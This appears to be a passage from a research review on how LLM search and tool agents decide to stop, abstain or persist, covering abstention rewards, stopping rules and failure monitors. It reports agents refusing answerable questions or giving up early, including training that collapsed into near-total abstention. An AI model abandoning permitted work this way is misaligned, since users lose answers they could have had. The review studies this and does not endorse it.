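| Stated budget | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| Stated stopping rule | −0.31 | +0.09 | −0.18 | +0.08 |
| Stated budget and price per call | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.19 | +0.09 |
| Running count of useless results | −0.24 | −0.14 | −0.15 | – |
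| Rule enforced by the harness | +0.33 | +0.37 | +0.33 | +0.33 |

The table shows the time-matched contrast for each condition. Permission made Qwen3-8B stop earlier, but not because of what it had found. When the tool would have recovered after three failures, the agent answered 55% of questions before seeing any real result. Permission barely changed the success of the other two small models.

Telling the small models their action budget made them answer at the deadline. With a tool that failed throughout, 51–79% of their answers came at the last possible action. When the researchers doubled the budget to 16 actions, the typical answer moved from the eighth action to the sixteenth. The agents made roughly twice as many tool calls but succeeded no more often. An agent like this would appear more persistent only because its developer had given it a larger budget.

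Writing the stopping rule into the prompt worked only partly, and only for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B. A penalty of 0.05 points per call, compared with 1 point for a correct answer, did not change how the small models stopped, and they still answered at the deadline. Claude Haiku 4.5 responded strongly to the penalty, answering 98.5% of questions when the tool failed throughout, but the number of useless results had almost no effect on when it stopped. With the penalty, its success rate averaged 66.3% across versions of the tool, compared with 51.8% without added information and 61.1% with the enforced rule. Doing well therefore did not require stopping based on the evidence.

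The enforced rule guarantees a positive contrast because the harness makes the decision. A control that replaced the agents' judgments with random signals, marked "useless" equally often, shows more clearly what the judgments contributed. The three small models did 1 to 3 percentage points better with their real judgments than with the random signals. Compared with no intervention, the rule raised average success by 2.6 to 9.7 points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. When the tool failed throughout, Haiku's success rose from 0% to 38%.

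The rule can also stop a model too early. The researchers set the limit at five useless results for tools that recovered after at most three failures. When a tool recovered only after five failures, the rule lowered Qwen3-8B's success from 41.0% to 19.7% and Qwen3-32B's from 42.7% to 29.0%. A harness that decides when to stop therefore still needs a good estimate of when further work will help.

### Reasoning, reinforcement learning and a stronger model

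More reasoning shortened runs but did not make the agents respond to the evidence. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B answered 97% of questions when the tool failed throughout, up from 11% with it off. But when the tool would have recovered after two failures, it answered 47% of questions before seeing any real result. Its time-matched contrast was +0.01. Its average success across four versions of the tool still rose from 46.4% to 54.0%, so giving up early had benefits as well as drawbacks.

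Reasoning seems to help more with deciding to start using a tool. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compares how often models judge a tool necessary with how often they call it. On tasks that always required a tool, Qwen3-235B judged the tool necessary 42.6 percentage points more often than it called it. In the reasoning version, the gap was 2.0 points. A model can therefore learn to call a tool when it judges the tool necessary without learning when to stop using it.

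Search-R1, an agent trained by reinforcement learning to answer questions with a search engine, behaved inconsistently. When the tool failed throughout, it answered from memory after one or two searches on 27% of questions and searched until its budget ran out on 45%. After judging results useless five times, it answered 29 of 165 questions (18%). But it also called 89% of real results useless, so the researchers compared runs by when the tool had actually failed. They found no sign that a longer failure made the agent more likely to stop. Search-R1's training rewarded correct answers, unlike methods that teach search agents when to give up.

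Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent that, without any added information, based its stopping partly on the evidence. At the same step, it was 12 percentage points more likely to answer if the tool had failed from the start than if it had failed from the third result. On a tool that failed throughout, it answered 69 of 100 questions. But the enforced rule took effect on 65 questions in a separate run, and the unaided agent used its whole budget on 29 of those. The rule raised its success on the failed tool from 40% to 51%, so even this agent did not always act on its own judgments.

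### Why the results differ

Showing the search agents the count did not make them use it to decide when to stop, so losing count does not fully explain their difficulty. Models can also ignore their confidence on a single question, which requires one judgment rather than the several a search agent has to combine. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on single questions, with an option to abstain and a stated penalty for errors. Abstention hardly changed as the penalty rose to 100 points. The prompting experiment by Mohamadi and colleagues had a similar result.

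The models' stated confidence was often useful even though they did not use it. The researchers replaced each model's own decision to answer or abstain by applying the λ/(1 + λ) threshold to its stated confidence. For GPT-5-nano on a set of very hard questions, this raised the average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, from −0.69 to about zero.

These results may be compatible with those of Kumaran and colleagues, because a model can abstain on the questions where it is least confident and still fail to adjust its threshold when the penalty changes. Kumaran and colleagues stated the required confidence as a percentage, whereas a model given a penalty has to work out the threshold itself. But this difference in prompts probably doesn't fully explain the results, because telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer had a negligible effect.

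When a model stops also depends on the options it has. Kumaran and colleagues let models abstain and encouraged caution, whereas agents in the search experiments could end a run only by giving an answer. In a variant of the search experiments, the researchers added a second search tool that always worked, which they described as slower and more expensive. When the main tool failed throughout, Qwen3-32B had switched by its fourth action on 95% of questions and Qwen3-8B on 73%, typically after the first useless result. These agents could act on a bad result when they had another way to continue. Llama-3.1-8B switched on only 17%, so offering an alternative was not enough for every model.

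Models also show a preference for acting in tasks where the correct response is to decline. On the AgentAbstain benchmark, Liu and colleagues found that 17 models were right an average of 80.6% of the time when they should act and 59.1% when they should abstain. Gemini 3 Flash had the widest gap, at 91.7% and 43.6%.

Another possible explanation is that different parts of a model's internal activity control what it says about an action and whether it takes that action. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this with safety judgments in three open models. They changed each model's activations to make it judge a tool call as forbidden. This reduced its preference for making the call only 1.0–3.6% as much as a change designed to act on the choice itself. The activations still contained information about whether the call was safe, so the model had not lost the judgment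 by the time it chose.

This may help explain the large steering effect in Gemma 3. Kumaran and colleagues built their vector from activations recorded while the model was choosing between answering and abstaining, so it may have acted on the choice as well as on confidence. Kumaran's later experiment with Gemma 4 is stronger evidence of a link between confidence and abstaining, because that vector came from activations recorded before the model was told it could abstain. But the safety experiment did not involve stopping, so the same separation may not exist for decisions to stop.

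Doubt about an answer and doubt about a source can also have opposite effects. When a model can abstain from a single question, doubt about the answer is a reason to stop. In the search experiments, stopping meant giving an answer, so doubt about the answer was a reason to keep searching, even when the agent knew the source was useless.

Suppose an agent thinks it has a 20% chance of being right if it answers now and a 10% chance if it continues. It should answer now, because running out of actions also counts as a failure. But an agent that answers only when it is at least 77% confident would keep searching until it ran out of actions, as many of the small models did when they knew their budget. No one has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, training that lowers an agent's confidence in its answers could make it quit sooner on tasks that let it say "I don't know" and work longer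 on tasks that require an answer.

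## Do abstention rewards shorten the work of search agents?

Search agents gather evidence over several steps before they answer, so their work is closer to a long task than answering the single questions discussed earlier. When researchers gave such agents a fixed reward for abstaining, some abstained on nearly every question. With more careful rewards, agents lost at most about five percentage points of correct answers on average and avoided many more errors than that. Similar agents trained only to be correct could answer between a fifth and a quarter of the questions these agents gave up on.

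Those figures show how often agents give up, but researchers have rarely counted how many searches the agents run first. The best counts come from work on SAAS, a method that penalizes unnecessary searches but does not teach agents to express doubt.

### A reward that depends on ability

*To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan et al., 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The questions came from HotpotQA and two similar datasets, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. The agent had up to 20 turns and could finish by replying "not enough information". The paper's method, abstention-aware reinforcement learning (AWA-RL), gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and an amount that varies by question for abstaining.

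To set that amount, the researchers first estimated p, the agent's chance of answering each question correctly, using a version of the agent that did not abstain. The base reward for abstaining is

1 − max(p, 0.05)^γ.

The exponent γ, which they call the courage factor, lies between 0 and 1. Lowering it makes abstaining pay less.

| Estimated chance of a correct answer | Reward for abstaining, γ = 1 | Reward for abstaining, γ = 0.2 |
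|---|---|---|
| 5% or less | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.04 |

Without the floor of 0.05 in the formula, abstaining on a question that the agent had never solved would earn 1, as much as a correct answer, and the agent would have no reason to search. The floor alone changes little, since abstaining on such a question still earns 0.95 when γ = 1. With γ = 0.2, it earns 0.45. If the estimates of the agent's chance of answering correctly are accurate, the agent does better to answer when that chance is above 50% with γ = 1, and above about 25% with γ = 0.2.

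A second adjustment depends on the whole batch of attempts. The base rewards imply an expected abstention rate, and the reward for abstaining falls when the agent exceeds it. Suppose the expected rate is 20% and the agent abstains 60% of the time, which is halfway from the expected rate to total abstention. The reward then moves halfway from its base value to −1, so a base reward of 0.45 becomes about −0.27, and abstaining earns less than a wrong answer. To keep the reward stable, the researchers average the excess over several batches. The adjustment also raises the reward when the agent abstains too rarely, so it holds the agent near a chosen abstention rate.

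Another part of the reward encouraged the agent to gather evidence: a judge model scored whether the documents it cited contained all the facts needed for the answer. The required format included citations even when the agent abstained, so an agent that expected to abstain could still earn more reward by finding more evidence.

### What the agents lost

Zhang and colleagues trained some agents from scratch and others after fine-tuning them on 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model. The table gives averages over the three sets of questions.

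| Starting point | Reward for abstaining | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on searches | None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% |
| Fine-tuned on searches | Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% |
| Fine-tuned on searches | AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuned on searches | AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 38.3% | 15.9% |
| From scratch | None | 49.3% | 1.7% | 49.0% |
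| From scratch | Fixed at 0.05 | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| From scratch | AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 45.9% | 24.6% | 29.5% |

With γ = 0.2, the fine-tuned agent's correct answers fell by 2.3 points and its errors by 15.7 points. A fixed reward of 0.2 reduced errors by about as much but lowered correct answers by 6.4 points, so tying the reward to ability helped.

The results behind this average varied by dataset. On HotpotQA and MuSiQue, the AWA-RL agent was as accurate as the agent without an abstention reward, or slightly more accurate. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, accuracy fell from 59.1% to 50.8%, while abstention rose from 3.0% to 34.1%. Per 100 questions, that is about 31 more abstentions, 23 fewer errors and 8 fewer correct answers.

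The collapse at a fixed reward of 0.05 is surprising, because an agent given a reward of 0.05 for abstaining should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 5%. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) proves a result that probably explains it. When a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, GRPO's division by the spread of rewards cancels the size of the difference between them, so a small reward pushes the agent toward abstaining as strongly as a large one. For example, if 12 of 16 attempts are wrong and 4 are abstentions, each abstention receives a training signal of +1.73, whether abstaining earns 0.05 or 0.5 more than an error.

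Yang and colleagues saw the effect in their own training. They penalized wrong answers by only 0.1 points, so an agent should answer whenever its chance of success is above 9%. With standard GRPO, their search agents abstained on 61–79% of answerable questions within 50 updates. The researchers avoided this by leaving out the division.

Agents that already knew how to search were harder to train into abstaining. A fixed reward of 0.2 for abstaining led to 92.1% abstention in the agent trained from scratch but only 23.9% in the fine-tuned one. Zhang and colleagues saw the same difference when they gave no extra reward for abstaining and instead made 30% of the training questions unanswerable. The agent trained from scratch then refused 52.2% of test questions, and its accuracy fell from 47.2% to 30.5%. The fine-tuned agent refused 1.8%, with no drop in accuracy.

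### Removing the safeguards one at a time

The closest thing to a direct demonstration that abstention rewards reduce an agent's willingness to try comes from an earlier method, Boundary-Aware Policy Optimization. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BAPO*, gave search agents 0.5 points for saying "I don't know", with three safeguards:

- Abstaining earned the reward only if none of the agent's eight attempts at the question was correct.
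- During early training, the reward was off unless abstentions fell below 5% of responses. It came on fully once accuracy on held-out questions stopped improving.
- Even then, the reward stayed off for questions where the eight attempts produced many different answers, which the researchers took as a sign that the agent was still exploring.

They then removed safeguards from the training of a 3B model and averaged the results over four sets of questions.

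| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correctness only | 45.1% | 0% | 54.9% |
| All safeguards | 44.8% | 16.8% | 38.4% |
| Without the check for varied answers | 43.3% | 20.4% | 36.3% |
| Without that check or the delay | 37.8% | 35.2% | 27.0% |
| 0.5 points for any abstention | 30.6% | 53.1% | 16.3% |

With all the safeguards, the agent lost almost no correct answers. Without the delay and the check for varied answers, it lost 7 points, and with a reward for any abstention, it lost 14. In each case the agent had a working search tool and could have answered more questions than it did. Liu and colleagues describe this as the agent using "I don't know" as a shortcut, but they do not report how many searches it made in the ablation, so it is unclear whether the agent gave up before or after searching.

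Teaching abstention by example can have an even stronger effect. The researchers fine-tuned a 7B model on its own correct attempts and on "I don't know" responses to questions it had failed every time. Its accuracy on HotpotQA was 24.5%, compared with 51.5% for the same model when only prompted.

### Were the abandoned questions solvable?

A lower abstention rate is better only if the agent could have answered the questions it would otherwise abandon. To check this, Liu and colleagues took the questions that BAPO agents refused and gave them to agents trained only for correctness. Given five attempts at each question, these agents failed on 74.7% to 76.7% of them, depending on model size. A similar agent could therefore solve roughly a quarter of the refused questions, though perhaps in only one of five attempts.

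Yang and colleagues made a similar comparison with single attempts. Their 7B agent abstained on 25.8% of questions from seven standard sets, and Search-R1, an agent trained only for correctness, got about 22% of those right. Their Llama-3.1-8B agent abstained on 33.7% of questions. A version trained only for correctness got 19.6% of those right, compared with 51.6% of the questions that the Llama agent answered. The questions the agents abstained on were therefore much harder than average, but the agents might have solved about a fifth of them.

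Whether those refusals were mistakes depends on how harmful an error would be. If the agent has a 22% chance of answering correctly, abstaining is better when a wrong answer does more than about 0.28 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. Users who can easily check answers would usually prefer an attempt, but those who act on answers without checking might not.

The agents were also poor at telling whether the evidence they needed existed. Yang and colleagues deleted the key passage from the collection for some questions, so that abstaining was the right response. Their 7B agent abstained on 37.6% of these questions, but also on 27.8% of the same questions with the passage intact. The Llama agent distinguished the two cases better, abstaining on 52.5% without the passage and 25.0% with it.

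### How long the agents searched first

The abstention rate doesn't show how long an agent searched before abstaining, and Zhang and colleagues do not report average search counts. In the one abstention they print in full, the agent searched six times for the length of the highways in a Chinese city. It identified the city as Nanjing, but the figure was missing from the Wikipedia text, apparently because of a formatting fault. The agent searched again, tried Beijing, considered guessing 338 km, and finally reported that it lacked the information. It was persistent and its abstention was reasonable, but the researchers chose this run as a good example, so it may not be typical.

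A later audit suggests that AWA-RL agents do not generally quit early. Yang and colleagues tested the published agent on 507 questions with the key passage deleted and a limit of four searches. The agent never explicitly abstained, and in 59.6% of runs it asked for a fifth search. Another 26.8% ended in a wrong guess. The agent had trained with a limit of 20 turns, so the four-search limit may have cut off runs that would have ended in abstention.

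An example from Liu and colleagues suggests the opposite. They asked two 14B agents where the director of the film *Winds of the Pampas* was born. The agent trained only for correctness made three searches, wrongly attributed the film to a director in its results, and answered "Shanghai". The BAPO agent made one search, found nothing about the film and abstained. This avoided an error but left two available searches unused.

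Developers can design training so that agents do a real search before they abstain. Before reinforcement learning, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned their agents on worked examples, keeping examples of abstention only if the agent had searched at least three times. During reinforcement learning, they gave the agent a bonus for finding the key passage and the articles leading to it, whether it then answered or abstained. They also cut the reward for a correct answer to a quarter of the usual amount if the agent had not found the key passage. This raised the confidence needed to answer from 9% to 29% and made further searching more attractive. The trained agent used at least three of its four allowed searches in 49% to 61% of runs.

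Most of that persistence came from the worked examples. When the researchers added eight false copies of a claim to the collection, the agent still found the key passage in 25.8% of runs. An agent trained with the same kind of penalty for errors but no worked examples found it in 9.4%. Agents trained only for correctness also stopped too soon in this test because they accepted the false answer. Search-R1's average, for example, fell from 2.49 searches to 1.89, so removing the reward for abstention does not guarantee a longer search.

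Parts of the reward unrelated to uncertainty can also change how runs end. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compares three rewards for correct answers. Agents rewarded only for exact matches hit the turn limit or failed to give a readable answer in 22.8% of runs. With partial credit for nearly correct answers and a reward for the right format, the rate was 5.0%. Researchers who compare two abstention rewards without accounting for such differences could mistake a formatting problem for a change in persistence.

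### Training agents to search less

SAAS, which Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, introduced, trains an agent to recognize when it already has enough information. For each training question, the agent makes four attempts without search and four with it. The comparison determines which searches to penalize:

- If at least two attempts without search succeed, the agent does not need to search, and every search costs 0.05 points.
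- If no attempt without search succeeds but at least one with search does, the agent loses 0.05 points for each search beyond the smallest number used in a successful attempt.
- In all other cases, searching costs nothing.

The penalty applies only to fully correct answers. With a limit of five searches, a correct answer always receives a reward of at least 0.75, so the agent cannot increase its reward by skipping a necessary search and answering wrongly. The agent also repeats the comparison throughout training, because it learns to answer more questions from memory as it improves.

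Training has two stages. In the first, the agent earns points only for its answers, which gives it time to learn what searching is good for. The second stage begins when accuracy stops improving, and it adds the penalty. During this stage, a 3B agent's average number of searches fell from about 2.0 to below 1.0, and answer quality dipped slightly before stabilizing.

When Tang and colleagues applied the penalty from the start, the 3B agent made 0.95 searches per question instead of 1.13, and its accuracy was 40.9% instead of 45.8%. They attribute the lower accuracy to the agent learning to avoid searches before it had learned to use them well. With a cruder, fixed penalty on search calls for every question, searches dropped sharply and training collapsed after about 250 updates. Effort and accuracy fell together in these versions. The abstention studies could not show this because they lacked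 search counts. But the drops came from a penalty on searching, so they are weak evidence about the effects of training an agent to admit doubt.

Even the full method seems to remove some useful work. The table compares two 7B agents, one trained with SAAS and the other trained only for correctness. Questions in the first three sets mostly require one fact, while those in the other sets require several.

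| Questions | Average searches, correctness only → SAAS | Accuracy, correctness only → SAAS |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2.26 → 0.56 | 73.9% → 74.0% |
| PopQA | 2.40 → 1.01 | 48.0% → 47.4% |
| NaturalQuestions | 2.32 → 0.74 | 48.3% → 47.8% |
| HotpotQA | 3.02 → 0.96 | 57.6% → 53.6% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 3.86 → 1.18 | 49.2% → 45.9% |
| MuSiQue | 3.63 → 1.30 | 25.3% → 22.6% |
| Bamboogle | 3.10 → 1.02 | 48.8% → 49.6% |

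On TriviaQA, the agent dropped three quarters of its searches without losing any points. On three of the four harder sets, it lost 2.7 to 4.0 points. The MuSiQue results suggest that this was because it dropped searches it still needed. On that set, the agent trained only for correctness made 8.1% of its searches, or about 0.3 per question, after it already had sufficient evidence. SAAS removed 2.3 searches per question. The model could answer only 8.8% of MuSiQue questions from memory, so most of the searches it dropped were on questions where it still lacked sufficient evidence.

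Many of those searches would have failed to produce a correct answer, since the more persistent agent still got three quarters of the MuSiQue questions wrong. Dividing the searches saved by the correct answers lost gives about 50 searches per additional correct answer on HotpotQA and 80 to 90 on the other two sets. If a search costs a fraction of a cent, most users would pay for the extra searches.

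### Short tasks and long ones

All of these tasks are short. BAPO allowed three searches, Yang and colleagues four, and SAAS five. AWA-RL had the highest limits, at 20 turns and 16,384 tokens of context. That context is about a quarter of the smallest workload in SkillHorizon, and the tasks are far shorter than AutoLab runs, which take 2 to 12 hours. A search agent also loses little work by abstaining, whereas an agent that quits a software project may abandon hours of usable work.

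Applying the same safeguards to long tasks would take a lot of agent time, because they rely on many attempts at each task to estimate what the agent can do. AWA-RL's training used 5,000 questions, with 16 attempts at each question in each of five passes, or 400,000 attempts in total. At four hours per attempt, that would be 1.6 million hours. Developers are therefore likely to teach abstention on short tasks and rely on it to carry over to long ones. None of these studies tested whether an agent trained that way would still finish a long task.

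## Is early doubt a good reason to stop?

If training makes agents quit sooner, the harm depends on how many of the abandoned runs would have succeeded. Giving up only on hopeless runs saves money and loses no successes, but an agent can do this only if its doubts predict failure before the run is finished. On long web searches, an agent's stated confidence halfway through a run predicts the outcome only slightly better than guessing, although it becomes a good guide once the agent has finished. Stopping on early doubt therefore discards many runs that would have succeeded, and it pays only when a success is worth no more than a few times the cost of finishing a run.

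Most of the evidence comes from existing models and separate monitors, not from agents trained to express doubt.

### Doubt in the middle of a search

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tracked confidence through long research tasks in *Last Step Matters*. They used 200 BrowseComp questions with answers that are hard to find online, 289 questions from its Chinese counterpart, and 157 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Five open models attempted each question eight times, with up to 80 calls to a search engine or page reader per attempt. The models gave a confidence score from 0 to 100 with every call. The researchers also calculated four measures of uncertainty from the probabilities each model assigned to its own tokens.

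They then tested how well each measure separated runs that would succeed from runs that would fail. No measure had an average AUROC above 0.60 at the halfway point, and all were still below 0.70 at 90% of the way through. Stated confidence reached 0.85 at the final step. Combining the measures did not improve on stated confidence at any point.

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to path switching, in which an agent drops one line of search and tries another. In one example, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for the clues separately, and its confidence fell from 70% to 60%. It then combined them in a search that it rated at only 55%, which led it to the right man, Francis L. Bartels. A rule that stopped the agent when its confidence fell below 60% would have ended the run just before it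 found the answer.

Agents switched at least once in 86.8% of BrowseComp runs, and 8.5 times on average. For one model, GLM-4.7, the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.49 to 0.57 just before the last switch, depending on question difficulty, and 0.74 to 0.82 five steps after it. An agent can't easily use this, because it doesn't know which switch will be its last.

The wording of the prompts may explain part of the result. In the main experiments, the model estimated how likely the next step was to bring useful information, not how likely the whole run was to succeed. Two other prompts, tested on one model, were about whether the current line of search would lead to the right answer, and they produced the same pattern. None of the prompts covered the chance of success if the model changed direction. An agent trained to predict the outcome of the whole run, like Hathidara's, might do better.

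Early confidence was more informative on command-line tasks, where an agent's actions change files and earlier mistakes are harder to recover from. For three models, the AUROC at the halfway point was between 0.66 and 0.78. Agents also changed direction less often, doing so in half of the runs. The web searches sometimes contained evidence of failure that the agent's confidence did not reflect. A second model that looked for repeated failed searches reached an AUROC of 0.68 halfway through GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs, compared with 0.56 for the agent's own confidence.

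### Agents that can declare a task impossible

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked models more directly whether a run could still succeed. Five models, including GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.7, worked on box-pushing puzzles, search questions, software repairs and managing a simulated electronics distributor. The researchers recorded each run without enforcing a budget, then replayed it turn by turn, asking the same model either to estimate a range for how much more budget it would need or to declare the task impossible. The budget was a number of tokens in the first three settings and a combination of money, time and warehouse space in the fourth.

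In runs that failed, the models predicted failure late. After using 60% of the budget, they still rated success as feasible more than 70% of the time, and that rate fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. They also tended to underestimate how much more budget they needed.

Even so, ending each run at the first "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model, but lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. On software repairs, stopping would have saved 7% to 51% of the tokens spent on failed runs, and none of the sampled estimates would have ended a successful run.

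With the simulated distributor, the warnings were less selective. GPT-5.2 Instant recognized all 64 infeasible runs as impossible at some point, and stopping them then would have saved 91% of their tokens. But it also declared feasible runs impossible 176 times. The researchers asked for about ten estimates per run, so these errors must have affected at least 18 of the 64 feasible runs.

Training improved the judgments but also made the model more cautious. Lin, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 794 examples from the puzzles, and its accuracy at distinguishing feasible from impossible positions rose from 25.5% to about 90%. In one version, three more passes through the examples raised the share of impossible positions it recognized from 75% to 87% but lowered the share of feasible positions it accepted from 100% to 94%.

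Reinforcement learning without this fine-tuning led two versions to declare every position impossible. The reward was 0.2 for a correct "impossible" and up to 1.8 for a narrow range that contained the true figure. A model that could not yet produce such ranges could earn points only by answering "impossible", much as in the abstention trap. A harness that stopped a run whenever the model answered "impossible" would end every run at the first turn.

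### Deriving a stopping point

A better rule would compare the value of continuing with the value of stopping. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives such a rule for a model writing out the solution to a problem. A correct final answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The model can also quit at any token for a fixed reward r, which represents the value of handing the problem to a person or a stronger model.

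Suppose that the model quits at some point with probability q, and that continuing has an expected reward of W. Its expected reward is then

qr + (1 − q)W.

This is a straight line in q, so the best choice is always to quit for certain or to continue for certain. The model should quit when W is less than r. But W depends on whether the model will quit later, which the rule is supposed to decide. Davidov and colleagues therefore replace W with V, the chance of a correct answer if the model never quits. They prove that quitting whenever V falls below r does at least as well, on average, as never quitting.

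This rule can still stop too soon, because continuing keeps open the option of quitting later. Suppose that r is 0.4 and that the next step will either raise the chance of success to 0.7 or reduce it to zero, with equal probability. V is then 0.35, so the rule quits and earns 0.4. A model that takes the step, and quits only if the result is bad, earns 0.55 on average:

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55.

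Davidov and colleagues call this the "option value of waiting". They prove their rule is the best possible only for a model that already produces the best available solution every time, in which case further steps reveal nothing new about its chances. An agent exploring an unfamiliar codebase is far from meeting this condition.

In the experiments, a small network estimated V at every token from the model's internal activations. It was tested on GSM8K and on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. The last column of the table follows from the other numbers.

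| Model and problems | Accuracy without quitting | Share abandoned | Accuracy on the rest | Correct answers per 100 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3, GSM8K | 87% | 10% | 92% | 87 → 83 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM8K | 88% | 10% | 92% | 88 → 83 |
| Phi-3, OlympiadBench | 16% | 90% | 64% | 16 → 6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, OlympiadBench | 43% | 90% | 91% | 43 → 9 |

The rule identified weak solutions better than methods that decided at one fixed point. With 90% of OlympiadBench problems abandoned, the best of those methods reached 34% accuracy for Phi-3 and 75% for Qwen. On average, the rule acted in the first half of the solution. Abandoning 10% of problems this way saved 63% to 86% as many tokens as declining the same share before starting.

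But on GSM8K, roughly half of the solutions the rule abandoned would have been right. This matters a great deal unless a stronger model takes over. The derivation also keeps r fixed, even though an agent that has nearly finished has less to gain from stopping. Davidov and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest a reward for quitting that depends on progress.

The experiments used single written solutions, but internal activations can also predict failure in agents. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a usable signal after the first round of interaction, with detectors set to keep 90% of the runs that would have succeeded. A model whose stated confidence predicts failure poorly may therefore still have better information internally.

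### What a warning is worth

Suppose an agent starts 100 runs, 40 of which would succeed. Partway through, a warning flags 70% of the runs that would fail and 30% of those that would succeed. Stopping every flagged run ends 42 failing runs and 12 that would have succeeded, so the number of successes falls from 40 to 28.

Whether stopping the flagged runs is worthwhile depends on the value of a success and the cost of the remaining work. Suppose the remaining work costs 10 per run and a stopped run produces nothing of value. Continuing all 100 runs then costs 1,000, and continuing only the 46 unflagged runs costs 460.

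| Value of a success | Continue all runs | Stop flagged runs | Stop all runs | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −400 | −40 | 0 | stop all |
| 30 | 200 | 380 | 0 | stop flagged |
| 45 | 800 | 800 | 0 | tie: continue all or stop flagged |
| 100 | 3,000 | 2,340 | 0 | continue all |

Stopping the flagged runs is the best policy when a success is worth between 1.6 and 4.5 times the cost of finishing a run. Above 4.5 times the cost, even a flagged run is worth finishing, because 12 of the 54 flagged runs would succeed. Below 1.6 times, no run is worth finishing. Many useful tasks are probably above this range. For example, a software fix that saves an engineer a day is worth far more than a few dollars of computing.

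A less accurate warning is useful over a narrower range. In the web searches, a warning triggered by confidence below 80% at the halfway point caught 62% of failures. Of the runs it flagged, 68% failed, compared with 62% of all runs. These figures imply that it also flagged nearly half of the successes. By the same calculation, this warning should change the decision only when a success is worth between about 2.2 and 3.1 times the cost of finishing.

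Some developers care about the cost per success, because they can spend the savings on other tasks. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows that stopping lowers this cost only if the share of spending it saves exceeds the share of successes it loses plus the relative cost of monitoring. In the example, suppose all full runs cost the same and monitoring is free. A warning at the halfway point saves 27% of the spending but loses 30% of the successes, so each success becomes slightly more expensive. The same warning a quarter of the way through would save 40.5% of the spending and lower the cost per success by 15%.

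Cost per success can improve even when a monitor stops more successful runs than failed ones. Liang and colleagues trained a small model to predict failure from an agent's recent actions. On 213 coding tasks from SWE-bench Pro, it would have stopped about 40 of the 144 successful runs and 30 of the 69 failed ones, yet the cost per success fell by 24%. On the easier SWE-bench Verified, it kept 99% of the successes but caught only 5% of the failures, and the cost per success fell by 4.5%. A user who needs particular tasks done would judge the Pro result very differently from a company choosing among thousands of interchangeable tasks.

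### Hard tasks and bad attempts

Stopping could make more sense if the agent used the steps it saved to try again. In the example, the 54 flagged runs would have produced 12 successes if continued. If the warning detects bad attempts at ordinary tasks, fresh attempts might succeed at the usual rate of 40% and produce about 22. If it detects hard tasks, fresh attempts would again produce about 12, and the agent would have run the early steps twice.

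For coding agents, the early signals mostly reflect the task. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 147,002 recorded runs to test whether failure could be predicted 20,000 tokens into a run. In the largest set of runs, 87.5% of agents had already run tests by then. One predictor used counts of the agent's actions, and the other was a small model trained on the text of the run. Both had an AUROC of about 0.50, which is chance level, at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task. This is consistent with Hathidara's finding that trained confidence ranks tasks better than attempts, although *Continue or Restart?* did not use the agents' own stated confidence.

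Restarting therefore did not help. The researchers simulated restarting runs from scratch under several token limits. Letting the original run continue solved more tasks at a lower average cost in 216 of 224 comparisons. In the largest set of runs, with a limit of 75,000 tokens, continuing solved 46.2% of tasks, compared with 41.5% when a predictor chose which runs to restart.

Stopping a weak run early can help if the next attempt keeps its work. Srinivasan and colleagues cite results from *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026), in which a monitor stops weak coding runs and passes their edits to the next attempt. With the monitor set to flag 25% of successful runs, this method raised one model's share of solved tasks from 66.6% to 71.8%. Restarting without the edits raised it only to 66.8%.

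### When to check, change course or stop

Doubt about one approach is a reason to try another, as the agent did when it combined the clues about the headmaster. It is weak evidence that the whole run will fail, so the agent should usually do a quick check before deciding to stop.

An imperfect check can still be worthwhile. Suppose checking each flagged run in the example costs 2 and gives the right verdict 80% of the time. On average, the check lets 9.6 of the 12 good runs and 8.4 of the 42 bad ones continue. If a success is worth 45, stopping all the flagged runs and continuing them all have the same expected value, and checking them first gains 144 over either option. Under these assumptions, checking is the best choice whenever a success is worth between 30 and 105.

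Doubt is a better reason to try again once the agent has an answer. Li and colleagues compared two methods. One paused to reflect whenever the agent's confidence fell below 80% during a run. The other let the agent finish, then started again if its final confidence was below 90%, with a warning that the earlier answer was probably wrong. With a similar number of steps, the second method was more accurate for both models tested, on all three sets of questions.

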